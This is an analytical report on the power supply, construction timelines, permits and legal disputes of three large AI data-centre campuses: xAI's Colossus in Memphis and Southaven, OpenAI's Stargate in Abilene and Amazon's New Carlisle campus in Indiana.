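Musk may have meant both Memphis campuses, although his post named only Colossus 2. Epoch AI put Colossus 1 at 340 MW that winter, so the two together had 579 MW of IT power, or about 811 MW of facility power. The total passes a gigawatt only if the second cluster at Colossus 2 was already running. Epoch dates that cluster to April from a satellite image, and the chips could in principle have started some weeks before the image was taken. With the second cluster, the two campuses would have needed about 1,160 MW of facility power at full load, but their turbines and the grid connection at Colossus 1 could deliver only about 890 MW in January. The cooling for the second cluster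 was also unfinished.

As a statement about what was running in January, Musk's gigawatt figure was about four times too high in IT power and three times too high in facility power. In April, Epoch's estimate was 490 MW. The better defence is that "gigawatt" described the planned size of the campus, the first part of which had been operational since October. However, the promise of an upgrade to 1.5 GW doesn't fit this reading well, because it suggests that the first gigawatt already existed.

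Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt of facility power between April and June 2026, and a gigawatt of IT power by late November. By Epoch's estimates, Amazon's New Carlisle campus reached a gigawatt of facility power earlier, in March. It is unclear which campus reached a gigawatt of IT power first, because New Carlisle's inferred date of 19 October falls within the period when Colossus 2 could have done so.

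### A year without a permit

xAI told MDEQ in July 2025 that it wanted to build a large permanent plant in Southaven and to run portable turbines there until it had a permit. On 29 July the department agreed in a two-paragraph letter. It considered the turbines "mobile", because each would stay on a trailer, and "temporary", because each would remain for less than twelve months. It also asked xAI to keep emissions low, given the area's existing air quality problems. The first turbines began arriving on 1 August.

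The twelve-month limit applied to each turbine separately and did not cap the number of turbines, which reached 69 within a year. Any of the first turbines still on the site in August 2026 would have exceeded the limit. The March permit did not cover the temporary turbines, and under Mississippi's rules, getting a permit later does not release an operator from liability for building without one.

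According to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the 27 turbines on site in early 2026 could emit about 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The next largest industrial source in the Memphis area emitted 743 tons in the most recent reporting year. The permanent plant would emit almost 425 tons, with more than twice the generating capacity of the 27 turbines. By October 2026, Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) put the temporary fleet's potential emissions above 5,000 tons.

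These are calculations of what the turbines could emit, and the site has no permit that would require xAI to monitor their actual emissions. Of the 33 turbines that opponents counted in April, the 14 smallest had catalytic equipment to reduce pollution. xAI's consultant had said that the 25 MW models used water to reduce nitrogen oxides and still emitted 25 parts per million, compared with the 2 parts per million that xAI's permit application assumed for the smaller model with a catalyst.

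### The lawsuit

The NAACP, represented by SELC and the environmental law group Earthjustice, gave notice in February 2026 that it intended to sue. The NAACP (2026) filed its complaint on 14 April over the 27 turbines xAI had installed between August and December. On 6 May it asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the turbines while the case continued.

The central question is whether a power plant on trailers is a "stationary source" of pollution, which needs a permit before construction. Mississippi's rules define a stationary source as any building, structure, facility or installation that emits regulated pollutants. The NAACP argues that the Southaven plant clearly fits this definition, however long the turbines stay. Each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about as long as two semi-trailers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises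 Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*.

The NAACP also has to show that the pollution harms its members, some of whom live less than a mile away. Part of its evidence comes from xAI's air modelling for the permanent plant. The model predicted that pollution up to 20 kilometres from the stacks would exceed "significant impact levels", and the temporary turbines could emit several times as much nitrogen oxide as that plant. This evidence is useful but indirect, because the model covers different machines and the levels are thresholds for assessing a permit.

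xAI asked the court on 15 June to dismiss the case. It argued that the turbines were "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules, as MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026) reports, and that it had relied on the regulator's decision. It also challenged the NAACP's standing to sue, according to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), and the constitutionality of lawsuits by citizen groups under the Clean Air Act. Its practical argument was that a sudden loss of power would largely shut down its chatbot, Grok, and disrupt other AI services. This is plausible for a campus with no grid supply, but xAI created that dependence itself by expanding without a grid connection.

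The federal government sided with xAI. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, the U.S. Department of Justice asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then have it dismissed, arguing that cutting off the campus's power would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official declared under oath that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. The Pentagon also had a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

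Both attempts to end the case failed. On 19 October the court let the government join but found that the Clean Air Act did not allow the government to dismiss a citizens' lawsuit on its own authority. On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's motion. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brown accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but held that the court was not bound by it. Brown wrote that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted. Brown also rejected the constitutional argument, because citizen groups sue on their own behalf and do not exercise the government's executive power.

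The ruling removes xAI's main legal defence, whereas the Memphis appeal board had left the county's exemption for temporary turbines in place. The ruling does not stop the turbines or impose a penalty, but the NAACP is seeking both, and an order to install the best available pollution controls. An injunction would hurt xAI far more than fines would. The maximum fine is $124,426 a day for each violation, so a single violation lasting from 1 August 2025 to the October ruling would cost at most about $57 million. By comparison, Anthropic alone pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two Memphis campuses. SpaceX warned investors that injunctions or revoked permits could damage its AI business, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*.

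Neighbours have filed a separate lawsuit over noise. Gaffney describes a constant drone in nearby houses, despite a $7 million sound wall. xAI and SpaceX have asked a federal court to reject several of the residents' claims, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

On 22 November 2026, Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* still listed the 30 October decision as the latest development in the pollution case. It listed no injunction or final judgment.

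## OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas

OpenAI's first Stargate campus was built on open land in West Texas that already had a 200 MW grid substation. Getting from land clearing to first power took 16 months, twice as long as at Colossus 2, which started with a warehouse. Epoch AI estimates that the campus now has 824 MW of IT power in eight buildings, of which Oracle has confirmed 618 MW. The campus also has a gas plant of about 360 MW, but the first building did not need it.

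### Who builds, owns and uses it

Lancium owns the land, built the first substation, and was building a second, of 1 GW, in March 2025, according to the city's development agency, Develop Abilene (2025). Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency mining company, leases part of the land and constructs the buildings. A $15 billion joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure pays for them, according to Husch Blackwell, a law firm that worked on the deal. Oracle leases the buildings, fills them with its own Nvidia chips, and supplies the computing power to OpenAI.

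Work on the Abilene campus began before Stargate existed. Oracle originally planned to lease the site to Microsoft for OpenAI's use, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus*. In January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre programme, and Abilene became its first site.

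Crusoe reports when a building is energised or operational, while Oracle reports how much capacity it has delivered to OpenAI. Most reports put the campus at 1.2 GW, which is facility power. Epoch puts facility power at 147 MW per building, or 1,176 MW for all eight. IT power is about 103 MW per building.

### Eight buildings

Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to 31 May 2024. The table gives Epoch AI's dates for the buildings and the main evidence for each.

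| Date | Buildings running | IT power (MW) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 | Crusoe's announcement four days later, and satellite images |
| 24 December 2025 | 1–2 | 206 | Inferred from a state filing; Oracle confirmed 200 MW on 22 April 2026 |
| 23 May 2026 | 1–4 | 412 | Inferred |
| 10 September 2026 | 1–6 | 618 | Oracle's statement to investors |
| 1 November 2026 | 1–8 | 824 | Inferred |

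Crusoe (2025) announced on 30 September that the first phase, two buildings, was running early training and inference work. Epoch counts only one of them as running from that date, because trucks and construction equipment were still around the second. Some servers had probably started earlier, because racks had been arriving since June and Oracle (2025) described the campus as "up and running" in a fact sheet dated 23 September. 30 September is therefore best read as the date the first building was full.

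Company statements from April to June 2026 conflict on when Buildings 3 and 4 became operational. Oracle wrote on 22 April that 200 MW, or two buildings, was operational. Epoch assumed the next two would take another month and estimated a date of 23 May. But Crusoe (2026) said on 9 June that two buildings were operational and six were under construction. According to The Next Web's *Oracle spent $55.7 billion on data centres in a single year*, Oracle told investors later that month that it had delivered 42% of the campus's capacity and would deliver another 35% within three months. That 42% is about 346 MW, or 3.4 buildings.

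Oracle said on its September results call that it had delivered 131,000 chips to Abilene from June to August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Crusoe has said each building holds 50,000 chips, so six full buildings hold 300,000. Subtracting the summer's deliveries leaves 169,000 at the end of May, or 42% of the campus's eventual 400,000. Subtracting the spring's roughly 69,000 leaves about 100,000 at the end of February, enough to fill Buildings 1 and 2.

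By this calculation, Oracle filled Building 3 and part of Building 4 between March and May. Epoch's 206 MW increase for May would then be about 65 MW too high, with the missing capacity coming online within weeks. Crusoe's June statement is harder to reconcile with Oracle's. Crusoe may have counted a building as under construction until all work on it ended, or repeated an old description of the site.

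The September figure is the most reliable in the record. Oracle put the six delivered buildings at "618 megawatts and 75% of total capacity". Epoch assumes that "delivered" means the chips were installed and ready to use. At least part of the campus was running demanding workloads by then, since Oracle also said that OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model there.

The campus added 515 MW in the eleven and a half months between first power and that statement, or about 45 MW a month. Over the summer it grew at about twice that average rate. The 131,000 chips that arrived then correspond to about 270 MW, or 90 MW a month, which is as fast as Colossus 2 grew between October 2025 and June 2026.

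### The last two buildings

Oracle gave no date for Buildings 7 and 8 on its September call, and Epoch's entry cites no company statement that they are running. Headlines on Crusoe's news pages from 22 October to 2 December mention a scholarship fund and a donated truck in Abilene but no finished buildings.

Epoch compared satellite images to estimate that Building 8 would start running on 1 November 2026. Building 8 looked much the same in late March 2026 as Building 3 had in late September 2025, so Epoch assumed that it would also start running seven months later. Epoch based the seven months on Building 3 starting in April 2026, but its timeline now gives Building 3's start date as 23 May. Using the later date moves the estimate for Building 8 to about 18 November.

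At Oracle's summer delivery rate, the 100,000 chips needed for the last two buildings would take about ten weeks from the end of August, which suggests a similar time. Crusoe (2026) said in March that it expected to complete the campus by the end of the year. All eight buildings may well have been running by early December, but the most any company has confirmed is 618 MW. If the last step happened on 1 November, the average since first power rises to 55 MW a month.

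### Two substations and a gas plant

Lancium's first substation dates from 2022, and Lancium expanded it in 2024. Its 200 MW capacity could comfortably supply Building 1. Epoch considers it large enough for Building 2 as well, but by Epoch's figures the two buildings need 294 MW of facility power at full load. The substation could supply both only if their combined draw stayed below about two thirds of that, which is within the usual range for average draw but leaves no capacity for peaks.

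The gas plant is east of Building 2. It has ten turbines: five Titan 350s from Caterpillar's subsidiary Solar Turbines, and five GE Vernova LM2500s, which are adapted from jet engines. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* gives their combined capacity as 360 MW and dates their construction from December 2024 to January 2026. Only five were in place when Building 1 started.

The second substation was unfinished in September 2025, close to completion in mid-January 2026, and looked complete in an image from late July. Satellite images cannot show when it went live, but Oracle's September 2026 statement gives a rough latest date. Six buildings need 882 MW at full load and perhaps 530 to 710 MW on average. Without the second substation, the campus would have had at most 560 MW from the grid and the turbines together, so the substation was probably carrying load by September 2026.

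The table compares the campus's power needs with the capacity of its equipment, in megawatts. The substation column shows what the equipment can carry, which may be more than ERCOT, the grid operator, allowed the campus to draw.

| Date | Facility power at full load | Substation capacity | Gas turbines |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 147 | 200 | 5 of 10 in place |
| December 2025 | 294 | 200 | Nearly complete |
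| May 2026 | 588 | 200, or 1,200 if the second was live | 360 |
| September 2026 | 882 | 1,200 | 360 |
| November 2026 | 1,176 | 1,200 | 360 |

### Stopgap or backup?

At both xAI sites, turbines powered the computers because the grid could not. The Abilene turbines came too late to do this for Building 1, which did not need them because the first substation could supply it. If they served as a stopgap at all, it would have been from Building 2 onward, starting in December 2025, when the campus's full load exceeded the first substation's capacity, and lasting until the second substation went live.

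Crusoe has consistently described the plant as backup. Its *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) says that the campus draws mainly on the ERCOT grid and that the turbines would "ultimately" be backup, which leaves open the possibility of an earlier use. Cleanview suspects the turbines may have been the primary power for training, which tolerates interruptions better than inference, until the full grid connection arrived. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published in April, also describes the supply at the time as a mix of on-site gas and grid power.

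The only direct observation of the gas plant running is a thermal image from late March 2026, published in Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*. It shows one of the ten turbines running. One turbine delivers about 35 MW, so the plant was supplying only a small part of the power that two busy buildings use. The turbine could equally have been running for a routine test. Crusoe told Floodlight that the turbines would only provide backup power.

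This evidence suggests that the plant was built as permanent backup and probably supplemented the grid supply for a few months. A record of the turbines' running hours would show how much it was used.

A pending application supports the view that the turbines are for backup. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* describes a request to let each of the five GE turbines burn diesel for up to 200 hours a year. Diesel would be useful mainly if the gas supply failed in an emergency.

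### What the air permits allow

Unlike xAI's temporary turbines, the plant had permission to operate, which Crusoe got through fast-track permitting. Floodlight found that the Abilene campus had used two Texas permits for smaller sources of pollution, the "permit by rule" and the "standard permit," neither of which requires an environmental study or public notice. Under these permits, the ten turbines and 62 diesel generators may release over 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, plus 1,000 tons of other pollutants. The turbines may run continuously, so the permits would allow a permanent power supply as well as backup.

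These are upper limits, and a plant that runs only in emergencies would emit far less. Crusoe says catalytic equipment cuts the turbines' emissions to a tenth of those from gas or diesel piston engines.

TCEQ's draft *Federal Operating Permit*, which compiles the site's authorisations, dates the turbines' permit to 22 January 2025. Floodlight dates it to 2024, so the January date may belong to a revised version. The draft also lists the site's 62 diesel generators, which total about 170 MW, although Crusoe had presented the turbines as a cleaner alternative to diesel backup. Together, the turbines and generators could supply about 530 MW, less than half of the full campus's load.

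Crusoe has since applied for a major permit, which does require public comment and an environmental review. The application covers 41 more turbines and 18 more generators. Their proposed emissions of nitrogen oxides total about 760 tons a year, according to TCEQ's summary. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), told Floodlight that all of the turbines should have been in one application. Splitting a project in this way may violate the EPA's policy of judging it as a whole. TCEQ did not address the case but said it only issues permits that comply with state and federal rules.

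The order of the permits matters more to residents than their category, because most of the campus is already running by the time the major permit for its expansion opens for comment. Omaira Garcia, who lives about 500 yards from the gas plant, learned of the data centre after construction had begun, and she learned of the 41 further turbines from Floodlight's reporters.

### Why Buildings 3 and 4 came five months later

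Crusoe planned much of the gap from the start. It began building the second phase in March 2025, nine months after the first. By Epoch's dates, Buildings 3 and 4, which are in the second phase, started running eight months after Building 1, so they took slightly less time to build.

They were finished later than Crusoe had planned. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that building permits listed a completion date of March 2026. Epoch's date is May, and the chip deliveries suggest that Building 4 was not full until June.

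Unfinished interiors and equipment are the best-supported cause. In mid-January, Building 3 had all its power and cooling equipment but construction continued around it, and Building 4 still lacked about a fifth of its chillers. Both looked complete on 24 March, but fewer cars were parked outside them than outside the first two buildings, and Epoch took this as a sign that Buildings 3 and 4 were still starting up.

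Judging by the delivery figures, Oracle brought almost no additional chips to Abilene before March, either because it had none to spare or because the buildings were not ready. The second explanation seems more likely, since deliveries increased just as the buildings neared completion. If there was a shortage, it had eased by the summer, when deliveries nearly doubled.

The second substation may have delayed Buildings 3 and 4, depending on how Crusoe used the turbines. If they were part of the regular supply, they raised the total to 560 MW, almost enough for four buildings at full load. If Crusoe kept them in reserve, the first substation could not supply a third building, and Buildings 3 and 4 had to wait for the second. The second substation may also have been late. According to promotional material from May 2025 described by Floodlight, the campus would have 1.2 GW of contracted power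 by the end of that year, but the substation was still not quite finished in mid-January 2026.

There is little evidence that weather delayed the new buildings. The Information reported that the campus went offline for days at a time in its first winter, according to Cleanview, which attributes the outages to problems with power and cooling equipment. These outages affected buildings that were already running. Repairs could have taken engineers away from the new ones, but Cleanview doesn't say that they did.

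A labour shortage looks no more likely. W.Media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* reports that Crusoe had more than 5,600 construction workers on site each day in August 2025, and about 7,000 by the time it raised the last piece of the final building's frame late that year. Crusoe could still have been short of a particular trade, such as electricians, because it had six buildings to finish at once.

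The rest of the second phase slipped further. Crusoe had planned to complete all six buildings by mid-2026, and W.Media still reported that date when the last building's frame went up. By March 2026, Crusoe had moved the date to the end of the year.

### Are Stargate sites slower and costlier?

Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, concluded in mid-2026 that OpenAI's Stargate sites were taking longer and costing more than competitors' data centres. It blamed the decision to build power plants on site. It compared completion dates in building permits with satellite images and company statements, and the sites' cost per gigawatt with that of data centres that rely on the grid.

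Cleanview counted 12 months from the start of above-ground work on the first two Abilene buildings to Crusoe's announcement in September 2025, the fastest it had measured. It criticized the progress after that. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which started at around the same time and runs on grid power, passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Cleanview put its capacity at five times Abilene's.

That ratio compares New Carlisle's facility power with a figure for Abilene that is close to its IT power. By IT power alone, New Carlisle still had 4.4 times as much, at 910 MW to Abilene's 206 MW, but Abilene had tripled its capacity by September.

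It is less clear that the gas plant caused the delay. The first two buildings relied mainly on the grid, and the turbines were finished months before Buildings 3 and 4. Colossus 2 is a strong counterexample, because it ran entirely on gas and reached 946 MW by June 2026. On-site power may delay other Stargate sites. Cleanview points to Project Jupiter in New Mexico, where the state's land office blocked a gas pipeline in March. But none of those sites was running when Cleanview wrote, so its finding about speed is based largely on Abilene.

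Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told students at Stanford that the company's data centres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, according to Cleanview. A typical data-centre building costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt without chips, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to Crusoe, because grid customers also pay for power plants through their electricity bills. Lochmiller's figure may not apply to Abilene. The $15 billion joint venture for the 1.2 GW campus works out at $12.5 billion per gigawatt, although the $15 billion may exclude some of the power equipment.

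Cleanview's article includes no reply from OpenAI or Crusoe. The closest thing to a response came on Oracle's September call, when Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, said that Abilene "continues to deliver at an extraordinary pace". That was a fair description of the summer but not of the preceding winter.

### Microsoft takes the expansion

In September 2025, Oracle and OpenAI announced a possible 600 MW expansion near the campus. The plan later grew to bring the whole site to 2.1 GW, but in March 2026 OpenAI withdrew and chose to put the capacity elsewhere. Nvidia and Meta reportedly showed interest in the land, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*.

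On 27 March, Crusoe announced that it would expand the campus for Microsoft instead, adding two buildings next to the existing eight, with batteries and a 900 MW power plant on site. Each new building will have 336 MW of IT power, more than three times as much as an OpenAI building. Crusoe expects to energise the first in mid-2027. Based on completion dates in regulatory filings, Epoch expects the two to begin operating in September and November 2027.

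Epoch lists the expansion as a separate data centre because Microsoft will own its chips. The expansion's 672 MW will therefore not count towards Stargate Abilene, which will stay at 824 MW unless Oracle replaces the existing chips there or OpenAI finds more land.

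## Amazon's Project Rainier in New Carlisle, Indiana

Amazon took its campus near New Carlisle, in northern Indiana, from farmland to an estimated 1,037 MW of IT power in 32 months, mostly by repeating one plain building design. The campus appears to have run on the public grid from the start. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on its Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designed.

Project Rainier is the whole cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic. Besides New Carlisle, it includes sites in Mississippi and Pennsylvania (Albergotti, 2025, *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*). New Carlisle's figures exclude those sites because they are separate campuses.

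### Eighteen buildings

When Amazon announced the $11 billion campus in 2024, the president of the county's board of commissioners said construction would take place "over the next decade", according to ACHR News. Epoch AI estimates that 16 buildings were running a little over two years after land clearing began on 9 February 2024.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power (MW) | Basis of the estimate |
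|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2025 | 1–7 | 398 | Roofs complete for more than five months |
| 23 December 2025 | 1–11 | 626 | Roofs complete for more than seven months, generators apparently finished |
| 23 March 2026 | 1–16 | 910 | Time that earlier buildings took from the same stage |
| 19 October 2026 | 1–18 | 1,037 | Roof dates, plus extra time for unfinished cooling units |

All four dates are inferences, and the first is the least certain. DataCenterNews reports that construction began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months, which would be around April 2025. PPC Land reports that Amazon brought Project Rainier online in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch's June date falls between the two. The seven buildings are unlikely to have started on the same day, so the campus probably either had some servers running before June or started with less than 398 MW.

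From June 2025 to March 2026, the campus added nine buildings, or 57 MW a month. The growth looks steady partly because Epoch assigns almost exactly the same power to each of the first 16 buildings. The pace then slowed, and Buildings 17 and 18 were still unfinished in June 2026. Including those two buildings, the average since the campus first powered up is about 40 MW a month.

### Half a million chips

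In October 2025, Matt Garman, head of Amazon's cloud division AWS, told CNBC that Anthropic was already running about 500,000 chips in Indiana, as Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* reported. At the time, Epoch AI estimated that the site had 398 MW of IT power across seven buildings. That works out to 796 watts per chip and about 71,000 chips per building.

Another Amazon figure supports Epoch's estimate. Ron Diamant, the chief designer of Trainium, told Albergotti that Project Rainier needed roughly a gigawatt and could reach a computing speed of 1,300 exaflops. Albergotti put the number of chips at a million, so each chip would need about 1 kilowatt. If Diamant meant facility power, dividing by a PUE of 1.2 gives 833 watts of IT power per chip, and 500,000 chips would need 417 MW, 5% above Epoch's estimate. If he meant IT power, 500,000 chips would need 500 MW, which is 25% above Epoch's estimate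 but within its usual error.

Estimating from computing speed gives a similar result. Epoch estimates the first seven buildings' computing capacity at 300,000 H100-equivalents. Using Diamant's figure for speed per chip, that is about 457,000 Trainium2s, which fits Amazon's "nearly half a million". The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch used chip data and outside reports to make its estimate.

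Amazon's statements are less consistent about where the chips were. In one article, Amazon says Project Rainier as a whole has nearly half a million chips and is spread across multiple data centres. If some of those chips were outside Indiana, the seven buildings were either not full or smaller than Epoch thinks. Epoch relies on Garman's statement, which is more specific than the article.

Sources also conflict on when the total reached a million chips. Albergotti reported on 29 October that Claude was running on a million Trainium2s. The summary of Amazon's article describes that number as already reached, but the text gives it as a target for the end of the year. The next day Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, spoke of "500,000 plus chips going to 1 million". Jassy's version fits Epoch's estimates best. By the same conversion as before, New Carlisle had room for about 720,000 chips in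 late December and did not have room for a million until March 2026, so any chips beyond its capacity would have been at other sites.

Most of the chips were serving users in late 2025. According to Albergotti, Anthropic used some of them for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when more people used Claude.

### One design, repeated

Each building has more than 200,000 square feet of floor space and, by Epoch's estimate, about 57 MW of IT power, little more than half that of a building at Abilene. The buildings use outside air for cooling instead of relying on large chillers. Amazon says they need no cooling water from October to March, and need it for only a few hours on an average day the rest of the year.

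Cooling with outside air is practical partly because the servers draw relatively little power for their size. Amazon links 64 Trainium2 chips into a unit called an UltraServer. At about 800 watts per chip, one unit needs roughly 50 kilowatts, about half as much as an Nvidia rack with 72 chips.

The design suits a steady increase in capacity because crews can repeat the same job and Amazon can open each building as soon as it is ready. Amazon also has less equipment to wait for. In January 2026 one of the Abilene buildings still lacked a fifth of its chillers, whereas at New Carlisle's first 16 buildings the backup generators were usually the last visible items to be installed. Epoch left Buildings 12–16 out of its total in February 2026 because a few generators looked incomplete.

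The same simplicity makes the campus's power hard to estimate from above, because there are no rows of fans to count. Epoch instead multiplies its estimate for a typical building by the number of buildings, so any percentage error in that estimate carries over to the campus total. If the true power per building were 20% lower, the March 2026 total would fall from 910 to about 730 MW.

DataCenterNews reported a plan for 30 buildings that would use 2.2 GW in total, which gives some support to Epoch's figure of 57 MW of IT power per building. If the 2.2 GW is facility power, each building would have about 61 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2.

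Buildings 17 and 18 seem to differ from the first 16. Epoch lists them at about 63 MW each and mentions cooling units beside them. It also lists nearly 40% more computing capacity per megawatt for them than for the first 16, the same ratio it uses for later buildings with the newer Trainium3 chip. Epoch has probably assumed newer chips in these two buildings, although its summary names only Trainium2.

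### Existing lines and existing power plants

Amazon chose the site for its access to transmission lines, according to DataCenterNews. The local utility is Indiana Michigan Power, a subsidiary of American Electric Power (AEP). *AEP Supplemental Projects* (2024), a presentation published by the regional grid operator, PJM, describes AEP's plan for the connection. An unnamed customer had asked for 1,100 MW near New Carlisle. The presentation calls the work "Project Amazing" and names one of the new stations Larrison Drive. Amazon's campus is on Larrison Boulevard, so the customer was almost certainly Amazon.

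AEP planned two new 345-kilovolt stations, Larrison Drive and New Prairie, beside the campus's own substations. It could cut into two existing lines and route them through the new stations, so it didn't need to build a long new line. The estimated cost rose from $156 million to $185 million between June and October 2024, when AEP added work on circuit breakers at an older station.

The 1,100 MW request nearly matches the roughly 1,090 MW of facility power that the first 16 buildings need at a PUE of 1.2. Buildings 17 and 18 raise the full load to about 1,240 MW, so either the outside-air cooling uses less power than a PUE of 1.2 implies, or Amazon has since secured more than 1,100 MW.

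The timing fits less well, because under the October 2024 plan the stations were to enter service on 15 December 2026, almost 18 months after Epoch's date for first power. AEP may have finished the work early or in stages. The Larrison Drive station alone was to serve 550 MW, enough for the first seven buildings, which need about 480 MW at full load. By December 2025 the campus had 11 buildings and a full load of about 750 MW, so it probably needed the second station, or another connection, about a year ahead of the plan.

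Amazon buys the power on terms that Indiana Michigan Power agreed with several data centre developers and consumer groups. The terms apply to new sites of at least 70 MW, according to Utility Dive. Customers commit to at least 12 years, may take up to five years to reach their full load, and pay for at least 80% of the power they have reserved, as Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indiana ratepayer advocates hail ‘landmark’ settlement with data centers, utility company* reported. Allowing up to five years to reach full load suits a campus that opens a few buildings at a time.

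The electricity came mostly from plants that were already running. A full New Carlisle campus would add about 30% to Indiana Michigan Power's previous peak demand of about 4,000 MW. The utility's list of new resources (Indiana Michigan Power, 2025) has only 280 MW of solar and 100 MW of wind starting in 2025 and 2026, plus 202 MW of capacity bought from a gas plant, which was far too little for the first 16 buildings. Membership in PJM's regional system let the utility draw on many other plants while it arranged more supply of its own.

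### No sign of stopgap power

Amazon, which counts two campuses in New Carlisle, says the regional grid powers both and its diesel generators are only for emergencies. The generators run about ten hours a year on average, mostly for tests and maintenance, according to ABC57's *Backup diesel generators at AWS Data Center Campuses in New Carlisle*. Epoch's timeline mentions generators but no turbines or other power plant.

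The main reason for doubt is the planned date of the AEP stations. Diesel generators could in principle have covered a gap, but running hundreds of megawatts on diesel for months would have been expensive and very noticeable. State inspectors checked the generators in 2026 and found several permit violations, but none of those reported was for excessive running. An early or partial grid connection is more likely.

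Amazon did not need stopgap power in New Carlisle because it requested grid power early, at a site beside large existing lines. AEP presented the request to PJM's planning committee in October 2023, more than three months before land clearing and 20 months before first power. xAI, by contrast, chose its first Memphis building only months before it wanted to start. Amazon does plan to use stopgap power at a $10 billion campus in North Carolina, where 57 diesel generators are to run until the grid connection is ready (Rives and Bennett, 2026).

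### Buildings 19–32

Amazon has cleared land for another 14 buildings just south of Buildings 9–16. Epoch expects them to add 888 MW and bring the campus to 1,925 MW on 17 March 2028. It bases the power estimate on an air permit application from May 2026 and assumes the buildings will use Trainium3 chips, which would more than double the campus's computing capacity.

The application concerns backup generators. ABC57 examined a social media post that gave figures of 414 additional generators and 909 in total, and Amazon confirmed a total of 911 across its two campuses. If the 414 are for Buildings 19–32, the new buildings will have about one generator for every 2.6 MW of facility power, almost the same ratio as the existing buildings.

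The date is much less certain than the size. Epoch says that foundations and a substation were visible in May 2026, and adds 22 months, the time Buildings 1–16 took from a similar stage. But its entry for 3 June describes the same land as bare, with no foundations. If the June entry is right, Epoch started counting too early. On the other hand, Amazon is unlikely to wait until all 14 buildings are ready before opening the first. The forecast implies an average of 52 MW a month after October 2026, slightly slower than the campus grew in its first nine months.

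Electricity may be harder to get this time for the new buildings, which would need about 1,070 MW of facility power. PJM's *AEP Supplemental Projects* (2025) records an unnamed customer's request for 692 MW more at a proposed station in the New Carlisle area, but only by June 2029. If the customer is Amazon and this is the supply for Buildings 19–32, Amazon would have to wait for part of their power or get it elsewhere.

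Indiana Michigan Power is also short of generating capacity. From June 2028 it will buy at least 697 MW from a gas plant that has operated since 2004, but mainly to replace a coal unit due to retire in 2028, according to the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Order of the Commission* (2024). It is also acquiring a 318 MW gas plant in West Virginia, which will count towards its supply from 2028. In April 2026 it asked to acquire a planned 918 MW gas plant, according to Around Fort Wayne's *I&M Files for Additional Generation to Meet Customers’ Future Energy Needs* (2026). It expected a decision by the end of the year.

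### Local objections

The generators drew objections before the first building opened. The state published a draft air permit in October 2024 and received enough comments to hold a public meeting that December, according to the Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of Public Meeting* (2024). Environmental groups worry about the diesel exhaust. Amazon says all its critical backup generators in Indiana have emission controls that meet Tier 4, the strictest standard for diesel engines.

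Those controls have not always worked. Parrott (2026) reported in *Amazon data center violates air permits in multiple ways* that exhaust temperature sensors had failed on four dates. Amazon had also installed two 1,600-kilowatt generators where the state had approved 1,500-kilowatt ones, and had started equipment without filing a required affidavit. Ben Inskeep of the Citizens Action Coalition, a consumer group, said the violations fitted a pattern and that Amazon was "not above the law". Amazon blamed an administrative error for the two generators and said it had corrected its procedures. The state took no legal action but said it might if Amazon committed further violations.

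Residents have also raised concerns about the aquifer and wetlands. Amazon responds to concerns about water use by citing its outside-air cooling. Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025) reports that the buildings need water for under 2% of the year, or less than 175 hours. Amazon itself describes needing water for a few hours a day for six months, which would be at least twice as long. Neither figure covers the effects of construction. The state ordered a halt over wetlands in 2025, according to Construction Review Online (2025), and in June 2026 it sought comments on another Amazon project in New Carlisle that would affect two wetlands and several ditches.

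The dispute over electricity bills extends well beyond New Carlisle. In Earthjustice's *Indiana Utility I&M Proposes More Than $7 Billion Generation Plan*, the Citizens Action Coalition objected that Indiana Michigan Power wanted to build and buy power plants for Amazon and Google without assigning 80% of the cost to them. Several cities wanted the utility to track those costs separately and charge them directly to the data centres.

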